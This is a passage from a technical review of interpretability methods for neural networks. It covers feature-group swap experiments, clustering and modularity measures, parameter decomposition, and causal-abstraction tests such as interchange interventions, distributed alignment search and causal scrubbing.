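| Books | 90 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Products | 132 | 23.5 | 34.1 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

In the headline rates, a swap counts as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of the three fields and, if none worked at the default strength, a range of strengths. This is a reasonable way to test whether the groups contain enough information to redirect the model. The first column of percentages is a better guide to how often a swap will work on the first attempt.

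The controls had fewer chances. The random control got three sets of features and the influence-matched control got one, though both had a search over strengths. This probably doesn't explain most of the gap on capitals and books, because a single fixed choice of fields also did far better than either control. Oddly, the paper gives a success rate on capitals of 4.6% for single random sets at the default strength, but only 0.7% for the best of several attempts. Both figures are far below the rates for the real groups.

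Using fewer fields often worked better. For capitals, amplifying the state and capital groups succeeded in 43.6% of swaps, but adding the city group lowered this to about 31%. For books, amplifying the book and author groups succeeded in 66.7% of swaps, but adding the character group lowered this to about 6%. Birardi and Paulo think the features for the first field (city or character) mostly represent what the model has just read, while the other two groups help determine what it writes next. If so, a diagram that shows all three groups as equally important would mislead readers about how to change the output.

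The strength of the amplification also matters. By default, the researchers amplified features by a factor of 20, but most of the successes in their later search were at factors near 2.4 or 6.9. Too much amplification can corrupt the output. In one attempt to change Ohio's capital to Oklahoma's, the model's first token was a fragment of programming code, and reducing the factor to 5 made the swap work. When the researchers raised the factor to between 50 and 200 on 80 near misses, none of them succeeded.

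The paintings result is weak. On the 56 pairs with an influence-matched control, the groups succeeded in 16.1% of swaps and the control in 7.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. First names are a poor target because a name like "Claude" has many meanings unrelated to painting. The groups for an artist and for the artist's first name also overlap, and these graphs had the highest share of error nodes. One of the few successes was a swap towards "Claude", which was already the model's third choice.

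Some failures show that a group's label was wrong. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer from the founder of Microsoft to the founder of Oculus, they amplified the "company" group for Oculus. The model responded with "Rift", the company's headset. Birardi and Paulo suspect that the "company" groups actually represent products. Removing a group would probably not expose a mistake like this.

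The random controls are further evidence that a swap is a stricter test than suppression. At the default strength, random sets of features removed the original answer in 74% to 88% of swaps. For three of the four kinds of question, they did so more often than the real groups. But they almost never produced the intended new answer.

### Are hundreds of features better than twenty?

On the Dallas prompt, probe prompting sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The result scored higher on completeness and replacement than the public hand-made graph, which has only 21 features.

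In swap experiments, Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states and tried to change each answer to "Austin", using either the automatic or the hand-made groups for Dallas. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the hand-made groups for 38. But the automatic groups amplified an average of 96.5 features at a time, while the hand-made groups amplified only four and worked at lower strengths. Most of the features that the software added therefore seem to have been unnecessary for changing the answer. They may still be needed for a full account of how the model reaches the answer, which is closer to what the completeness and replacement scores measure.

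The researchers also shuffled the labels of the hand-made groups and repeated the test. The number of successes fell from 38 to zero. Shuffling the labels would not have changed the completeness and replacement scores.

Choosing features by influence alone was a poor substitute. Birardi and Paulo tried four such sets, and the best, the top 100 features, succeeded for only six states. In an earlier version of the test, they applied the software's labels to these sets and searched for the best combination of fields. The top 200 features then succeeded for 82% of the states, compared with 2% without the labels. The labels seem to help mainly by identifying which features to leave out.

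Dallas is the target in all these comparisons because it was the only prompt in the study with a public hand-made graph. In every condition, the software chose which features to suppress, so the test compares automatic and hand-made groups only for amplification.

### Addition is harder

Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems and got 1,885 groups. A language model sorted the group names by type. About 65% referred to visible tokens, such as particular digits or the plus sign, and 29% to producing a number. Only 12 names, fewer than 1%, referred to a step in the calculation. The results contained no recognisable paths like the ones Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude for the last digit and the approximate size.

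This problem didn't show up in the usual scores. On 20 of the addition graphs, the judge matched features to the right group 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A group of features that are all active on the digit 4 is coherent, but it doesn't explain how the model adds.

ADAG did better at finding relevant patterns. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 in Llama, which took about six hours on four GPUs, and divided the neurons into 256 clusters. In the graph for 18 + 24, one cluster is active mainly when the sum is near 40 or 140, and another when the sum is even. These patterns resemble the rough rules other researchers had already found in the model's arithmetic. ADAG probably did better because it compares neurons across thousands of sums, while Patel and colleagues start from descriptions of ordinary text, where a digit is usually part of a date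 or a price. The two teams also used different language models, which may explain some of the difference.

The interventions were less successful. When Arora and colleagues removed or doubled each cluster in the graph for 18 + 24, the top answer was always 42, and its probability never fell below 70%. The model may combine so many overlapping rules that it can lose any one of them and still answer 42. ADAG may also have used too many clusters (256), splitting one mechanism into pieces too small to matter individually. Removing several related clusters together would help distinguish these explanations.

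None of the three papers compares its groups with another pipeline's groups on the same graph. Birardi and Paulo designed their swap test to accept groups from any method, so it could rank all three methods on questions about capitals. Addition would need a different test, because a method can find the right intermediate state for almost every city and still miss how the same model adds two numbers.

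## Can modules be found without choosing a behaviour first?

ADAG, probe prompting and the language-model method all start from attribution graphs, so a researcher has to choose the prompts, and therefore the behaviour, before grouping anything. Other researchers have searched for modules across a whole network, which requires a general measure of which parts belong together, such as how strongly they are connected or how often they are active at the same time.

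### Clustering the weights

The oldest approach treats neurons as nodes and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of an edge. A good module has strong edges inside it and weak edges to everything else. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures this:

n-cut = sum over groups of (weight of edges leaving the group) ÷ (volume of the group)

A group's volume is the sum of its members' total edge weights. Suppose neurons A and B feed neurons C and D in the next layer. The edges A–C and B–D have weight 4, and A–D and B–C have weight 1. Each neuron's edges add up to 5, so a pair has a volume of 10. Grouping A with C and B with D leaves edges with a total weight of 2 between the groups, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Grouping A with D and B with C gives 1.6, which is worse.

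Modularity is a related measure, with higher scores being better. It is the sum of a contribution from each group, which is the share of all edge weight that lies inside the group minus the share expected by chance. The share expected by chance is the square of the group's share of the total volume. In the example, each of the two good groups contains 4 of the 10 units of edge weight and half the volume. Each contributes 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the modularity is 0.3.

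A clustering algorithm will find groups in any graph, so these scores need a baseline. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) compared trained image classifiers with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. In the small example, four of the six arrangements of the weights put both 4s on the same neuron, and the best two-group n-cut is then about 1.1. The shuffled copies have the same weights as the trained network, so if the trained network scores much lower, the reason must be where training put the large weights.

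Filan and colleagues divided small networks that recognise handwritten digits or clothing into 12 groups. A network with no structure would have an n-cut of about 11, and untrained networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4. Training usually lowered the score. Networks trained with dropout, or pruned by removing most of their weights, were typically more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were also typically more clusterable than theirs. But a mid-sized network trained on smaller photographs usually did no better than its shuffled copies unless it was trained with both dropout and pruning.

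To find out why clusters form, the researchers gave networks two digits side by side and had them output the last digit of the sum. A network can process each half separately before combining them. Relative to their shuffled copies, these networks were more clusterable than networks shown two examples of the same digit, but their raw n-cut was no lower. This modestly supports the idea that clusters reflect separate computations.

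Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters have specialised jobs. They compared the part of each cluster in a given layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. For an unusually large number of clusters, removal lowered accuracy more than removing the random groups did. But in several networks, removing the typical cluster lowered accuracy no more than removing a random group. A single artificial image could usually excite a whole cluster more strongly than a random group, which suggests that the cluster's members respond to related things. However, the clusters were not specialised for particular classes of image.

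Hod and colleagues also clustered neurons by how closely their activity was correlated. These clusters scored about as well as the ones based on weights, though the two methods may have found different clusters.

In a transformer, most components communicate through the residual stream instead of through a weight that joins them directly. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (a different Wang from the lead author of the IOI study), therefore calculated how well the output of each component lines up with the input of each later one:

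*C* = ‖*RW*‖ ÷ (‖*R*‖ × ‖*W*‖)

The earlier component writes to the residual stream through the matrix *W*, the later one reads from it through the matrix *R*, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, *C* is the absolute cosine similarity between the direction that one writes and the direction that the other reads. If the two components were oriented at random, *C*² would average exactly 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. In GPT-2 small *d* is 768, so a typical chance value of *C* is about 0.036. In the models Wang studied, 70% to 89% of pairs of heads were far above or far below chance.

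Wang clustered the heads in GPT-2 small into five communities, with a modularity of 0.283. One community contains all five heads that Wang counts as induction heads and two of the three IOI name movers. Removing this community reduced the model's ability to copy from earlier text by 94.7%. Removing the induction heads alone would probably have caused much of that loss, so the result is weak evidence that the other heads belong in the community. The community also mixes induction heads with name movers, which do different jobs and belong to separate classes in the IOI study.

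A map made from weights doesn't depend on any choice of text. But it shows which connections a model could use, not which ones it uses on a given input.

### Clustering features that are active together

Joint activity is easy to measure, because researchers only need to run the model on text and record what is active. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder by how often they occur in the same documents. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables, worked best. If two features each occur in 20 of 100 documents, they would occur together in about 4 by chance, giving a phi of 0. If they occur together in 16, phi is 0.75.

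The features in each resulting group also tended to lie close together in the space of the model's activations, rather than being spread evenly through it as the baseline assumed. The researchers call these regions lobes, by analogy with the brain. They found one lobe, containing features for code and mathematics, with all five of the co-occurrence measures they tried. A lobe covers a whole subject area, so it's much too coarse to represent a step in a calculation.

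*Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs groups of units with the groups of inputs that activate them. Its algorithm beat other clustering methods on a score that is higher when groups are active separately and similar in size. The algorithm was designed to maximise that score, so this result is better evidence that it optimises the score well than that the model has such modules.

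In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), Deng, Hu and colleagues found much smaller groups and tested them by intervention. They ran prompts through Gemma 2 2B and kept the five most active autoencoder features at each token in each layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. They then dropped features active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each connected set of the remaining features as a component.

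Only two or three components per prompt usually had a large effect on the output. Asked for the capital of China, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. When the researchers removed the China component, the top answer became "Madrid" at 39%, followed by other capitals. When they removed the capital-city component instead, "Beijing" fell to 6.4%, and "China", which had not been among the top five answers, rose to 6.7%. The China component therefore seems to represent the country, and the capital-city component the type of answer.

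The researchers also tried to change the concept in a prompt (such as the country), the relation (such as capital or currency), or both. To do this, they removed the components for the original concept or relation and amplified the components for a new one. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the model gave the intended new answer.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
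|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Word translation | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Verb transformation | 48 | 23 | 19 |

For country facts, using only the single most influential feature for each concept and relation gave 83%, 83% and 75%, so the groups do work better than single features. The method did much worse on verbs, and never produced a requested synonym, antonym or past tense by changing the relation alone. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle these relations better than any set of features. Removing verb components also lowered accuracy on the other two tasks to between 64% and 73%, while removing country components barely lowered accuracy on other tasks.

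The components depend on a chosen behaviour more than the method might suggest. Deng and colleagues chose the tasks, then picked and combined the final components by hand, using different rules for different tasks. The correlations also come from a few dozen tokens. Two features active only on the word "China" will be almost perfectly correlated even if neither affects the other, so a component may partly be a list of features that respond to the same word.

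Even so, looking for features that were active together found groups that a search of feature descriptions would have missed. None of the feature descriptions in the components for Spain mentioned Spain, and some components for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland.

### Clustering neurons that matter together

A neuron can be active without affecting the output, so *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. Its 10 million prompts were mostly ordinary passages from educational websites, Wikipedia and mathematical text, but about 5% came from smaller sources chosen for behaviours already known to depend on few neurons.

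For each prompt, they multiplied each neuron's activation by its gradient to estimate how much the neuron affected the probability of Llama 3.1 8B's top prediction. They kept the top five neurons in each layer. They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and searched the resulting graph for communities at six levels of detail.

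The researchers tested each community on new prompts. A community is necessary if removing it changes the model's predictions substantially. It is sufficient if the predictions stay much the same when they remove every other MLP neuron in the same layers, apart from a few that are important almost all the time. They also checked that removing the community along with those other neurons did change the predictions, because otherwise the sufficiency test would not show that the community mattered.

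One community has six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured changes with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping the six, along with four neurons that are always important, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed the group.

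The search produced thousands of communities. Some close brackets, others determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there", and one with eight neurons helps with addition. This last group is necessary for addition, though the search was not given a task. By contrast, each of ADAG's clusters for 18 + 24, found in a closely related model, could be removed without changing the answer.

The communities explain what the model does on only a minority of prompts. For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The figure falls to 8.7% if a community has to pass across at least four layers, and to 3.3% for twelve. Even these explanations are partial, because the attention heads and the MLPs in all other layers keep working normally during the test. The other prompts may depend on computations spread over many neurons, or the search may have missed the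 right groups.

### Splitting the parameters

All these methods start with units whose boundaries are already fixed, whether they are neurons, heads or features. Parameter decomposition instead looks for the units in the weights. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + *u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a subcomponent that measures how much of the direction *v* is present in the input and writes a proportional amount of the direction *u*. A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for a split in which the model needs only a few subcomponents for any given input.

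The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used attribution to estimate which parts mattered and kept a preset number of them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced both steps with a second network that predicts each subcomponent's causal importance, *g*, between 0 and 1. During training, the software multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output. A subcomponent therefore stays whole when *g* is 1 and may lose all, part or none of its value when *g* is 0. Another penalty pushes *g* towards 0.

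The random amounts matter because two subcomponents might have opposite effects that cancel. Removing both would change nothing, so they would look unnecessary, even though removing only one would change the output. The random amounts also prevent the decomposition from memorising its training data. Otherwise it could contain a separate subcomponent for every input that gives the right output but has nothing to do with how the model works.

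In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to an entire small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Besides random amounts, they used amounts chosen by an adversary to damage the output as much as possible. About 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token. With only the needed subcomponents kept, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training.

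The subcomponents in attention layers usually span several heads. One pair makes the model attend to recent tokens, and cancelling the interaction between the two subcomponents removes this behaviour from every head in the layer that showed it moderately or strongly. A researcher who sorts whole heads into classes would describe the same mechanism several times.

A mechanism can also involve more than one weight matrix, so Bushnaq and colleagues grouped subcomponents that the model tends to need at the same time. They looked for the grouping with the lowest description cost:

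cost = sum over groups of *s* × (log₂ *k* + *α* × *r*)

Here *s* is the number of token positions at which the model needs at least one member of the group, *k* is the number of groups, *r* is the number of subcomponents in the group, and *α* sets how much each subcomponent adds to the description length. Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so log₂ *k* is 10, and *α* is also 10. Two separate subcomponents, each needed at 100 positions, have a total description length of 2 × 100 × (10 + 10) = 4,000. If they share 80 of those positions, the merged group is needed at 120 and has a description length of 120 × (10 + 20) = 3,600, so merging is worthwhile. If they share only 50, the merged group's description length is 150 × (10 + 20) = 4,500, so they should stay separate.

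This rule makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose *α*, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully. They rarely used the groups, because most subcomponents were understandable on their own. The rule also counts only subcomponents needed at the same token, so it could separate the two halves of an induction head's attention calculation, which work at different positions.

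The evidence that the subcomponents are real units of the model is mixed. The method used roughly 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents at every capacity tested, from half to four times the original, while transcoders used more features whenever their dictionaries grew. This suggests that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting. But with enough searching, the adversary could still find combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents whose removal severely degraded the output.

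Bushnaq and colleagues also got rather different results when they repeated the run with different random seeds. The average cosine similarity between a subcomponent's output direction and its closest match in another run was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. The researchers suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms.

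### Dictionaries with several levels

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar doubt. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether larger autoencoders converge on a complete list of basic features. One test, called stitching, moved features from a large autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of them improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. Others could replace existing features that behaved similarly.

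A second test used a meta-SAE, an autoencoder trained on the output directions of another autoencoder's features. Many features were combinations of simpler ones, as a "Dallas" feature might combine "city" and "Texas". Small dictionaries therefore miss some features, and large ones contain features that can be broken down further. Leask recommends choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, so the number of parts in a circuit graph depends partly on the researcher's choice.

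Matryoshka autoencoders, named after nested Russian dolls, contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. For example, training might require the first 1,000 features to reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, and likewise the first 4,000 and all 16,000. The early features have to be general because they are also used without the later ones. This should make feature absorption less common.

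Both designs could reduce the grouping that feature splitting makes necessary. A researcher could use the general features for a simple diagram and the specific ones for detail. But an autoencoder's levels describe the model's state at one place. A supernode often spans several layers, as the Texas group in Gemma's Dallas graph does, so someone would still have to merge features from different layers. A meta-SAE also doesn't sort features into separate groups, because one feature can be a combination of several simpler ones.

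### Different criteria give different groups

Parts can belong together by one criterion and not by another, as some pairs from earlier examples illustrate.

| Pair | Strongly connected? | Active together? | Same function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" and "Texas" features | Yes | Yes | No, one leads to the other |
| "Texas" and "California" features | Probably not | Rarely | Yes, both supply the state |
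| Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small | Not directly, as they are in the same layer | Yes | Yes |

Grouping parts by strong connections tends to put the successive steps of a path together, which may be why induction heads and name movers share a community in Wang's map. Grouping by joint activity puts together parts that respond to the same text, whether or not they affect each other. Neither criterion would normally group the parts for Texas and California together, but a researcher who wanted a general account of questions about capitals would need them in one group.

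Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, measured a similar conflict when they clustered a model's possible answers to a question. Groups that were clearly separated by meaning could be poorly separated by the features that produced them, and vice versa. They clustered answers, not parts of the network, but the result is a reason not to use similar meaning as a substitute for similar computation.

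Shared function is the hardest criterion to apply to a whole network, because two parts can share a function only in relation to some output. ADAG addresses this by comparing parts' effects on the likely answers to a chosen set of questions. Shilov and colleagues use the model's top prediction on each of millions of prompts. They therefore don't have to choose a behaviour in advance, but they still have to work out afterwards what each community does.

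## When is a high-level variable a correct summary of many parts?

Clustering methods start from a network's parts and look for groups. Researchers can also start from the task and write down a simple account of how it might be solved, using a few variables such as "the state that contains the city". They then test whether sets of network components behave like those variables. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such an account correctly describes the network.

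### Intervening and translating in either order

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for computing each variable from others. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* introduces the idea with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. One hypothesis is that the network computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then outputs *S* + *c*. Correct answers can't confirm this, because a network that computed *b* + *c* first would give the same answers.

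To test the hypothesis, a researcher moves the value of *S* from one input to another. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), *S* in the simple model is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. Putting the source's value into the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the researcher suspects that a set of neurons *G* holds *S*, they record the state of *G* on the source, then run the network on the base, overwriting *G* with the recorded state and letting everything after it update. This kind of patching is called an interchange intervention. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, while 6 would mean that *G* had no effect.

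A single swap is weak evidence because different hypotheses can predict the same output. If *G* held *b* + *c* instead, the same swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. With (4, 6, 9) as the source, the output would be 13 under the original hypothesis and 16 if *G* held *b* + *c*, so this swap can distinguish them.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general definition. Let *L* be the network and *H* the simple model. An alignment assigns each variable *X* in *H* a set of components Π*ₓ* and a map π*ₓ* from the states of that set to the values of *X*. No component can belong to two sets, and a leftover set holds those that correspond to no variable. Together, the maps provide a translation τ from states of the network to states of the simple model, and a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the simple model. *H* is a constructive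 abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention *i* that ω can translate,

τ(*L* after *i*) = *H* after ω(*i*)

On the left, the researcher intervenes in the network and then translates the result. On the right, they translate the intervention and then carry it out in the simple model. The summary is correct if both orders always give the same result.

Once researchers have chosen the sets, that choice determines the maps for the variables between input and output. The state of *G* on an input translates to the value *S* has on that input. If two inputs with different sums leave *G* in the same state, the alignment fails.

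In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give an example of a variable that takes two neurons to represent. Part of a small network checks whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are equal. One neuron computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and the other max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are 0 if the inputs are equal, and exactly one is 1 if they differ. Neither neuron is enough alone, because each is also 0 in one of the two unequal cases. Together they represent a variable with the values "same" and "different".

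### Three ways to simplify a network

Every alignment combines three operations. Marginalisation ignores some components, variable merge treats several as one unit, and value merge treats several states of a unit as one value. Circuit researchers call the first two pruning and merging. Value merge is easier to overlook, and it can go wrong even when the simple model always gives the right answer.

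*Causal Abstraction* includes an example that shows the danger, apparently by accident. A network finds the larger of two positive numbers by computing max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁) and *x*₁ + *x*₂, then halving their total. The example drops the third unit, merges the first two, and reduces the merged unit to a yes-or-no variable for whether *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂. The simplified model outputs *x*₁ if the variable is yes and *x*₂ if it is no.

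Geiger and colleagues present this as a constructive abstraction, but the last step does not meet their own definition. With (5, 3) as the base and (10, 1) as the source, the variable is "yes" for both, so the simple model still outputs 5 after a swap. In the network, the swap gives the merged unit a difference of 9, so the output is (9 + 5 + 3) ÷ 2 = 8.5. The outputs differ because the network uses the size of the difference, which the yes-or-no variable discards.

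In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) say that two states can share a value of a high-level variable only if they have the same effects later on. They call this the abstract invariance condition. In their medical example, total cholesterol violates it because the total adds one type that lowers the risk of heart disease to another that raises it. The effect of raising the total by 10 therefore depends on which type went up.

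A supernode described by its total activity can have the same problem if its members have different weights. Features with opposite signs are exactly analogous to the two kinds of cholesterol.

Xia and Bareinboim still allow such summaries, but they reinterpret the merged value as a probability distribution over the states it covers. In one example, two kinds of cheap insurance plan have claim approval rates of 90% and 10%. If four in five of a company's cheap plans are the first kind, "cheap" means an approval rate of 74% at that company, while at a company with the opposite mix it means 26%. A merged circuit can be useful in the same way if its users know which prompts it averages over and don't apply its numbers to other prompts.

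### What does an accuracy of 80% permit?

Trained networks rarely match the simple model after every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps after which the two give the same output. IIA is a harder test than ordinary accuracy, because a network can solve a task perfectly and still have a low IIA if it solves the task differently from the simple model.

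A score of 80% can arise in very different situations. For example, the variable might work perfectly when the base and the source both come from a particular 89% of inputs, and fail otherwise (0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8). Someone who could identify that 89% would have an excellent explanation of most of the network's behaviour.

Alternatively, the group might do much less than the score suggests. On a yes-or-no task, perhaps half of all swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a group of irrelevant neurons would score 50%. A group that scored 80% might then have changed the answer in only 60% of the cases where it should have. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this problem by counting only swaps that should change the output. Readers need to know which swaps were counted to interpret the percentage.

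IIA is one measure of approximate abstraction. Defining such a measure requires choosing which interventions to test and how often, how to measure the difference between the two results, and how to combine the differences into one number. The score depends on these choices. One example in *Causal Abstraction* amounts to adding the last digits of two numbers and comparing the result with the last digit of their true sum. The two match unless there is a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits and creates a difference of 10. The summary is right 55% of the time, with an average error of 4.5 and a worst error of 10. Someone who needs a guarantee would care about the worst case, which IIA doesn't measure.

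Researchers can also train the network to pass these swap tests, as in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021).

### Looking for a variable in a rotated space

A variable may be present in a network without matching any set of whole neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with two neurons that help determine whether both of two inputs are true. The inputs are coded as 1 and 0, and the neurons hold them after a rotation by 20°:

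*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. If *h*₁ stood for the first input, then running the network on (0, 1) with *h*₁ taken from (1, 1) should output "true", because both inputs would count as true. But the neurons add up to only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". It outputs "true" if the researcher rotates the two activations back by 20°, swaps the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, because the first input is represented across both neurons.

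Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations automatically. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many dimensions, *k*, the variable should have. The software then performs swaps of the form

new state = *h*(base) + *R*ᵀ(*Rh*(source) − *Rh*(base))

Here *h* is the list of activations in the layer and *R* is a matrix with *k* perpendicular rows of length 1, each representing a direction. The formula replaces the base's values along those directions with the source's and leaves everything else unchanged. Training adjusts *R*, but not the network's weights, until the network's outputs after swaps match the simple model's as often as possible. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the idea to the language model Alpaca and also learned how many dimensions each variable needs.

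Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both mismatched. Their high-level model had two variables, one for whether each pair matched. DAS found an alignment in the first layer with an IIA of 100%, while the best alignment with whole neurons reached 73%. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of three runs and were measured on the swaps used for training.

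The researchers then tested whether the variable for the first pair represented a match or just stored the two objects. They searched for a second rotation that would isolate the first object's identity within that variable. The best one scored 51%, about chance, so the network seems to have represented the relation itself.

In a second experiment, the language model BERT had to decide whether one sentence implies another, for example whether talking in a taxi implies talking in a car. A variable for whether one word implies the other again scored 100%, but this time the researchers could split it into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The group apparently stored the two words, and later layers could still work out the relation between them. Replacing both words also replaces the relation, so the original test couldn't distinguish a stored relation from two stored words.

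A search with this much freedom can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that solved the matching task no better than chance. It failed when the hidden layer was small, but IIA rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. The failures reassured them that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure. But the rise in IIA is a reason for caution, because language models have very large layers and later proofs show that more flexible alignments can be far too permissive.

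Restricting the search to rotations limits this freedom and seems to fit language models reasonably well. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a nonlinear map, although other researchers had found some in small recurrent networks.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention tests whether changing a variable produces a new answer, while causal scrubbing tests whether the answer stays the same after changing everything that shouldn't matter. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe causal scrubbing in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* as a way to evaluate hypotheses about what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it.

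In the addition example, *S* is 3 for both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 9). If *G* carries only *S*, a researcher can give it the state from either input without affecting the result. To test this, they replace the state of *G* with its state on a random input for which *S* is also 3. They also replace the states of components that have no role under the hypothesis, using any random input. If the network still outputs 6 for (1, 2, 3), and performs as well as before on other inputs, the test has not refuted the hypothesis.

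This directly tests whether states that share a value have the same effects. It would have exposed the faulty yes-or-no variable in the network that finds the larger number, because (5, 3) and (10, 1) are both "yes" but aren't interchangeable.

A vague hypothesis can easily pass scrubbing. If someone claims that every detail of every component matters, there is nothing to resample and performance can't fall. A good result is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis allowed a lot of resampling. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* reports using the method on induction in a small language model and on a model that classifies sequences of parentheses.

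### Different simple models for different inputs

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an alignment with an IIA of 70% is mostly right or completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and used DAS to test seven possible variables in each layer: the three numbers, the three pairwise sums and the total.

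DAS could find each separate number up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, all the other variables were partly accurate. The most accurate sum of two numbers was *a* + *b*, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can add the first two numbers before it gets to the third.

The total had a perfect score in every layer, even the early ones, before the network had added anything. A group that contains all three numbers determines their total, so copying its values into a run on another input always carries the answer over. The researchers call this the trivial model because it has no intermediate steps and leaves the network a black box.

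Since the middle layers seemed to be in different states on different inputs, Pîslar and colleagues divided the inputs among several simple models. One input might go to a model that adds *a* and *b* first, and another to one that still keeps the numbers separate. Inputs that fit neither go to the trivial model. The strength of a combined hypothesis is the share of inputs that don't need the trivial model:

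strength = 1 − (inputs given to the trivial model ÷ all inputs)

Strength trades off against faithfulness (measured by IIA). Giving every input to the trivial model produces perfect faithfulness but zero strength, and replacing it with one detailed model raises strength to its maximum but usually lowers faithfulness.

To divide the inputs, the software first tests every pair of inputs on each candidate model, swapping in both directions. It then builds a set of inputs for each model, starting with those whose swaps succeed most often and stopping before the average accuracy falls below a chosen level. It assigns the largest set to its model and repeats the process on the remaining inputs.

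Combined models covered more inputs than single ones when the required accuracy was between 90% and 100%. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, single models covered about half of the inputs or fewer at perfect accuracy, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

When the requirement dropped to 80%, every model in the logic task, single or combined, covered all the inputs. Those models describe different stages of the calculation, so an 80% score is not enough to determine which stage the layer had reached. This is the best evidence here that 80% can be too low to choose between explanations.

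The combined models also have a weakness, because the inputs assigned to each model need not follow a rule that a person could state in advance. The software assigns inputs based on which swaps succeed, and it scores each model on swaps between the inputs assigned to it. A combination with a simple rule, such as one method for small numbers and another for large ones, would be a much better explanation than an equally accurate list of cases.

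### Finding variables without a hypothesis

For all of these tests, someone has to propose the variables. That is easy for addition but much harder for a task that nobody fully understands, such as protein folding. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) instead tries to learn the simple model from the network's activations.

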